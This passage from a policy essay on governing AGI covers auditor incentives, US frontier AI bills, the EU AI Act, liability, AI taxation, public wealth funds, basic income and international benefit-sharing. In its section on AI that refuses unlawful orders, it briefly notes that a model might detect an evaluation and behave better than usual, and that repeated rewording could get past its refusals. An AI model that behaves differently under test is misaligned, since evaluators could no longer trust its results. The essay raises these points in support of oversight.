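It also matters who pays the auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and faced spot checks. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. AI is harder to audit than factory pollution because experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe.

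In the United States, Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary review of frontier models before release. In August 2026 five Democratic senators complained that this oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (*Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If developers choose and pay these auditors, they will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

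Congress had three major proposals before it on 4 December 2026, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
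| Stage | Revised version of a July bill | New bill, announced 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Safety requirements | No binding federal standards | Approval before release | Government standards, with tests before internal use as well as release |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, which Hashim and colleagues think could stop fully automated AI research. These limits, together with tests before internal use, would make it harder for a company to build a decisive lead in secret. But most of the measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, which could be too late. If it became law in June 2027, they would start in December 2028, and Sam Altman expects AGI in 2028.

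Passing any of these bills will be difficult. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office presented the original FRONTIER Act as a bipartisan bill with a uniform national standard, which would have prevented a "patchwork" of state rules. Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined the revised version. A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By then 11 AI bills had cleared committee (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but none had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump still opposed regulation. Democrats will control Congress from January, but he can veto what they pass.

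States have moved faster. A 2025 California law makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill in 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

Most of these measures aim to prevent catastrophes. An evaluator testing whether a model would help someone build a virus would have no reason to ask whether a benefits agency could explain its decisions, or who profits.

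### Europe's AI Act and the right to reasons

The European Union's AI Act covers benefits agencies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, people may be unable to contest an AI's decision, such as one on an application for public benefits, when nobody can find out why the AI made it. The Act treats AI that controls access to essential public services as "high-risk". Such systems must keep records and allow human oversight, and people can ask what part the AI played in a decision about them. The Act also bans nine practices, including social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places.

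Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, took effect this month. Rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. But a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as benefits decisions by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products will apply from August 2028.

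One reason for the delay is that companies lacked technical standards for showing compliance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only bought time. The missing standards support part of that argument, but the delay also leaves claimants without protection for longer. Because the Act exempts military and national security uses, even its full version would not restrain a ruler who replaced intelligence analysts with AI.

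EU data protection law already gives residents the right to have a person reconsider a fully automated decision that seriously affects them. An agency could try to avoid this by having a caseworker approve whatever the AI recommends. In 2023 the EU's highest court made that harder by ruling that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

Individual rights still help only the people who use them. In the earlier example, a model wrongly refused 20,000 people and the tribunal corrected only 1,000 of those decisions. If the tribunal had to publish its rulings and could order the agency to recheck every refusal with the same fault, the other 19,000 people could get their money without appealing. Such a rule might have ended Robodebt in 2017.

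### Conditions in government contracts

A government can also protect people through the terms on which it buys AI. A contract could oblige the supplier to let investigators test the model, to keep old versions, and to help the agency move to a competitor. These conditions are easiest to obtain before the agency depends on the supplier.

Since 2020, Canada has required federal agencies to assess automated decision systems before using them, with stricter requirements for higher-stakes decisions. Britain requires central government departments to publish records of the algorithms they use, but a parliamentary committee found that they had published only 33 records by January 2025. Departments faced no penalty for ignoring the rule.

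Governments can also use their buying power to weaken safeguards, as the Pentagon did when it demanded that Anthropic remove limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Contracts are therefore a good way for a government to hold suppliers accountable, but they provide no check on the government itself.

### Making companies pay for harm

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In Europe, new product liability rules explicitly cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They let people claim for injury, damaged property or lost data, but not for a wrongly refused benefit. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

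Liability works poorly when the harm could exceed what the company owns. Suppose an AI company worth $2 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and could prevent it by spending $50 million. The expected damage is $100 million, so the precaution is worthwhile for society. But the company can't lose more than $2 billion, so its expected loss is only $20 million, and it saves money by doing nothing. Compulsory insurance could correct this if insurers could estimate the risk. Liability also depends on courts to enforce it, so it wouldn't restrain a president who had taken control of them.

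### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Some developers already train their models to refuse to help with a takeover. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, prohibits it from helping anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Such a rule matters most for models built for an army, but the constitution covered Anthropic's general models, and the company said that some of its specialised models did not fully fit it.

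The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law should require AI agents to refuse illegal actions, at least when they do government work. Evaluators could test this by giving a model pairs of orders that differ in one fact, such as whether a court had approved a search, and checking whether it refuses only the unlawful one.

Passing such a test would not prove much on its own. A model that refuses all 1,000 unlawful orders in a test might still obey up to about 3 in 1,000 similar ones, at 95% confidence. A plotter who could quietly try thousands of wordings might find one that worked. A model might also detect the test and behave better than usual. And whoever controls the model can retrain it, so a government would need to bar changes to a military model without the consent of, say, both the legislature and a court.

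### What should governments tax?

Even if these checks worked, income could still move from workers to owners. About three-quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*. *Position* gives their formula for the most a government could raise by taxing wages, as a share of GDP:

maximum revenue = s / (1 + εs),

where s is the labour share and ε measures how much people cut back on taxed work when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP when the labour share is 60%, 26% when it is 30%, and less than 5% when it is 5%. Governments in rich countries typically spend around 40% of GDP, so they would need other taxes long before wages disappeared.

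Korinek and Lockwood recommend different taxes for two stages. In the first, AI does more of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces. They say governments should tax consumption and rents at this stage, but not robots or compute, because taxing those would discourage investment. They would apply taxes on AI output ("token taxes") only to sales to consumers, because taxes on sales between businesses compound. A 5% tax on each of three successive sales could raise the final price by almost 16%.

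Rents are a better target because taxing them need not reduce supply. In the earlier example, a company leased out a chip for $5 an hour when $2 would have covered its costs and an ordinary return. A 50% tax on the extra $3 leaves the company with $3.50, so it keeps leasing out the chip. If competition had already pushed the price down to $2, the same $1.50 tax would make the chip unprofitable. In practice, tax officials would struggle to tell rent from the reward for taking a risk.

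Korinek discloses that he has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council, and AI companies would welcome advice not to tax compute. The advice follows a standard argument in public finance, but other economists are more open to taxing AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) distinguishes taxes on hardware from taxes on AI software, and cites a finding that taxing AI may become the best choice once office workers are worse off than manual workers. Sceptics in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) object that such taxes are hard to define and administer. For instance, a tax office would have to decide whether a spreadsheet that writes its own formulas counts as AI.

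Consumption taxes also have a serious weakness because they take a larger share of income from people who spend most of what they earn. Anna, the millionaire from the earlier example, earns $100,000 a year and spends $20,000. Ben earns $1,000 and spends $800. A 20% tax on spending takes 4% of Anna's income and 16% of Ben's. Korinek and Lockwood would address this by charging higher rates to people who spend more, or by using the tax revenue to fund benefits. But the money Anna reinvests would remain untaxed, and she could use that wealth to buy political influence.

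### When AGI owns the economy's growth

In the second stage, AI companies might run themselves and reinvest nearly everything in data centres and power plants. They would then show little profit and sell little to consumers, so the government would have to tax the resources they accumulate. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, compare setting this tax to deciding how much to harvest from a growing forest, with the best rate depending on how patient people are.

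Suppose AGI has resources worth 100, which grow by 20% a year before tax. If the government takes 15% of the total at the end of each year, it collects 18 in the first year and about 26 in the twentieth. If it takes 5%, it collects 6 in the first year but about 72 in the twentieth. The lower rate brings in more each year from the eleventh year on.

This assumes that the government can still collect the tax in the eleventh year. If AGI's owners became powerful enough to refuse, a government that had waited would have given up revenue for nothing. That political risk is a reason to start taxing earlier than the economics alone would suggest.

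Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that earlier economic changes also led, sometimes belatedly, to new taxes, such as the modern income tax in the early twentieth century and the value added tax later. That is encouraging, but the governments that introduced those taxes still needed their people's work.

### Owning a share

A government can also own part of AI companies. Korinek and Lockwood describe a public wealth fund as a kind of insurance, since it would earn little if AI fell short of expectations and a lot if AI transformed the economy. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for a tax that companies would pay in shares. If a company with 100 million shares issued 5 million new shares to a public fund, the fund would own almost 5% of the company.

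Shares in a parent company would keep their value even if the group moved its profits to a tax haven, but a country can't easily demand shares in a foreign parent. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites a related idea, universal basic capital, in which every citizen would get their own stake. That would leave less money for politicians to control, but poorer people might soon have to sell theirs.

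Since 1982, Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, although more people worked part-time. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. If people relied on such a dividend to live, they would need much stronger legal protection.

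Public funds are also vulnerable to theft and conflicts of interest. American prosecutors say officials and their associates took about $4.5 billion from Malaysia's 1MDB fund. A government with a large stake in AI companies would profit from their monopolies, so it might regulate them less strictly.

Poor countries may be wrong to save a windfall in foreign assets. *Harnessing windfall revenues* argues that countries short of capital should spend more on people alive now than a standard wealth fund would allow, because those people are poorer than their descendants will be. Building power lines may also do more good than buying foreign shares. But this advice concerns money from resources or aid. Shares in AI companies would be worth most if AGI took over a country's export industries, so a country like the Philippines might have good reason to hold some.

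### Basic income

A government could pay everyone a regular income from taxes or a fund. Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion, or roughly 10% of GDP. If AGI doubled output, the same payment would cost about 5%.

In an American trial by the research group OpenResearch, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. Iran began paying cash to most of its population in late 2010 to replace energy subsidies, and researchers found no general fall in work. But the payments stayed the same, and within a few years inflation had destroyed most of their value.

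Both cases suggest that cash does not make most people stop working, but that would matter little if AGI did the work anyway. They offer less evidence about whether a government would keep up the payments once it no longer needed the recipients. A payment linked to prices or national income would at least avoid the erosion by inflation seen in Iran, unless lawmakers removed the link.

### Company pledges

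O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020, in which a company promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous, such as more than 1% of world output. The promise costs little now because such profits are unlikely. Korinek and Lockwood like the idea because it requires no new tax.

OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and reserved the rest for its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it removed the caps and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company's shares. The nonprofit might still do well, but it would get much less than originally promised if OpenAI's profits became enormous. Two state attorneys general reviewed the change and could have challenged it in court, and a pledge without such outside enforcement would be even weaker.

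### What would 1% of world output buy?

All these schemes could share AGI's gains within one country. To see what sharing them worldwide might mean, suppose governments collected 1% of world output and divided it equally. World output is roughly $125 trillion a year, and there are about 8.3 billion people, so each would receive

0.01 × $125 trillion / 8.3 billion ≈ $150 a year.

The total, $1.25 trillion, is about seven times the roughly $175 billion that rich countries gave in official aid in 2025. An equal payment of $150 is less than 0.2% of average income in the United States and a fifth of it in a country where the average is $750. If all of the money went to the 800 million or so people in extreme poverty, each would get more than $1,500 a year, probably enough to lift nearly all of them above the poverty line. If AGI raised world output tenfold, the equal payment would be $1,500 per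 person.

If each country paid 1% of its output, the United States would contribute about $320 billion and its people would get back about $50 billion. In 1970, rich countries accepted a target of giving 0.7% of their national income in aid. In 2024, before the largest cuts, they gave about half that, and only four countries met the target.

No world body can tax a country that refuses. Money to spread AGI's gains would have to come through national tax offices, mainly in the countries with AI companies. Other countries could tax AI services bought by their own residents, but the companies' home governments can retaliate. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In January 2026, governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from key parts of the global minimum tax on company profits.

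### Why would the collecting countries share?

Precedents are mixed. A 1982 treaty made minerals on the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind" and created an international authority to share the income. The United States never joined, and in April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining there. France has had more success with a small tax on airline tickets, which has helped buy medicines for poor countries since 2006. It can collect the tax at its own airports without other countries' consent, but the sums are tiny compared with $1.25 trillion.

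Countries might agree to share AGI's gains out of self-interest if they did not know who would win them. Suppose three countries each have a one-in-three chance of winning all of AGI's $900 billion in rents. If they agree that the winner will keep $630 billion and give the others $135 billion each, every country still expects $300 billion on average, but none risks getting nothing. A country that is 90% sure of winning would lose about $230 billion on average by agreeing. This kind of bargain is therefore easiest to make early, before a likely winner emerges, and a country with no chance of winning has nothing to offer in exchange for a share.

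Some countries have other things to trade. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea control important steps in chip production. An agreement to limit dangerous AI would also need many governments to keep banned data centres off their territory, and they could ask for money in return. Rivalry between the United States and China might make both more generous, just as Cold War rivalry increased foreign aid. Most poor countries would have to rely on such motives, or on voters in rich countries who think sharing is right.

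### Giving other countries a say

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. According to the ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, participants discussed AI's opportunities, unequal access, safety and human rights. Urvashi Aneja, who runs an Indian research group, said that countries' lack of capacity to oversee AI was one of the least-discussed divides. Linda Bonyo of the Lawyers Hub in Nairobi complained that even well-meaning discussions took place mostly in Geneva. The meeting produced no negotiated agreement. The second Dialogue is due in New York in 2027, the same year as the scientific panel's first full report.

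At the launch of the panel's preliminary report, Guterres promised to propose ways to help countries build the capacity to deal with AI (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). He had already called for a Global Fund on AI, with a target of $3 billion for skills, data and affordable computing power. That is about 1% of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025, and less than 50 cents for each person in developing countries.

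Governments can also share compute directly. India lets its researchers and start-ups rent advanced chips at a subsidised price, often below a dollar an hour. If each chip cost $50,000, including its share of the building and power supply, the whole $3 billion fund could buy 60,000 of them. Those could run open-weight models for many schools and clinics, but they would be too few to compete in building AGI, since the largest private clusters already have several times as many.

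In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that the fund could make poor countries more dependent. If technology companies donated the compute, models and training, countries would get more AI, but the same companies would still control it. Even a locally owned data centre may rely on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud and OpenAI's models. McNeil argues that spreading AI and reducing its concentration are different aims, and that the UN treats AI's spread as inevitable but only criticises its concentration.

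This is a fair criticism of donations that tie a country to one supplier. But McNeil accepts that the UN can't force companies to give up control, and a clinic that refuses foreign AI may have no AI. The fund could reduce the danger by paying only for services that countries can move to another supplier, preferring open-weight models, and training people to test them.

Poorer countries are also writing their own rules. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, count about 13 African countries with AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025. The African Union's 2024 strategy includes risks that the EU's categories leave out, such as environmental damage and the loss of local knowledge, but it is not binding. Critics cited by Okolo and Raji warn that copied European rules may not suit countries with different laws and less capacity for enforcement. Small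 countries that buy AI together could demand better terms than any could alone.

The 2025 panel that warned about AGI proposed much stronger international institutions, beginning with a special session of the General Assembly. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) summarises the proposals.

| Proposal | What it would do | Main difficulty |
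|---|---|---|
| Observatory | Track progress towards AGI and warn governments | Companies could withhold their most important results |
| Certification | Check that an AGI is secure and under control | A safe AGI could still serve a dictator or a monopoly |
| Framework convention | Set shared aims, including a fair distribution of benefits | Countries with AI companies might not join |
| UN agency | Oversee AGI, if a study finds this feasible | Software is easier to copy and hide than uranium |

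In May 2026 Glenn was still suggesting that governments ask for the special session. He also proposed that a group of willing countries start studying an agency without waiting for the rest. That is more realistic than a universal treaty, because the United States voted against even an advisory panel. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, is an example of what an agency can and cannot do. It has detected undeclared nuclear work, but it could not stop North Korea from expelling its inspectors and building a bomb.

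### Could the controls do harm?

Strict rules can protect large companies they are supposed to restrain from smaller competitors. If a licence costs $20 million in tests and paperwork, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.2% of it, while a start-up with $40 million spends half. The original FRONTIER Act was meant to avoid this by setting requirements according to the developer's size. That helps small companies, but leaves open how to treat a small company whose model is as dangerous as a large one's.

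A licence also gives power to whoever issues it. An official who can block an unsafe model could also block one whose maker had criticised the president, and call both decisions national security. The senators' complaints about opaque reviews and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic show that this is a realistic concern. Under the SAFE AI Act, the power to block a release would belong to the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss. Written reasons, quick court appeals and a regulator whom the president can't easily remove would reduce the risk. An international agency with a monopoly on the most capable AGI would need even stronger limits, because no rival institution would exist to resist it if someone captured it.

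Delay could also lead to preventable deaths. If a new medical model would prevent 10,000 deaths a year in poor countries, holding it back for 18 months would result in 15,000 deaths it could have prevented. But rules on the most capable new models need not delay the older ones that clinics already use, and much of the benefit in poor countries depends on electricity, staff and medicines rather than on the latest AI. The concern about delay is a stronger objection to broad rules that put every medical or educational tool through the same approval as a frontier model.
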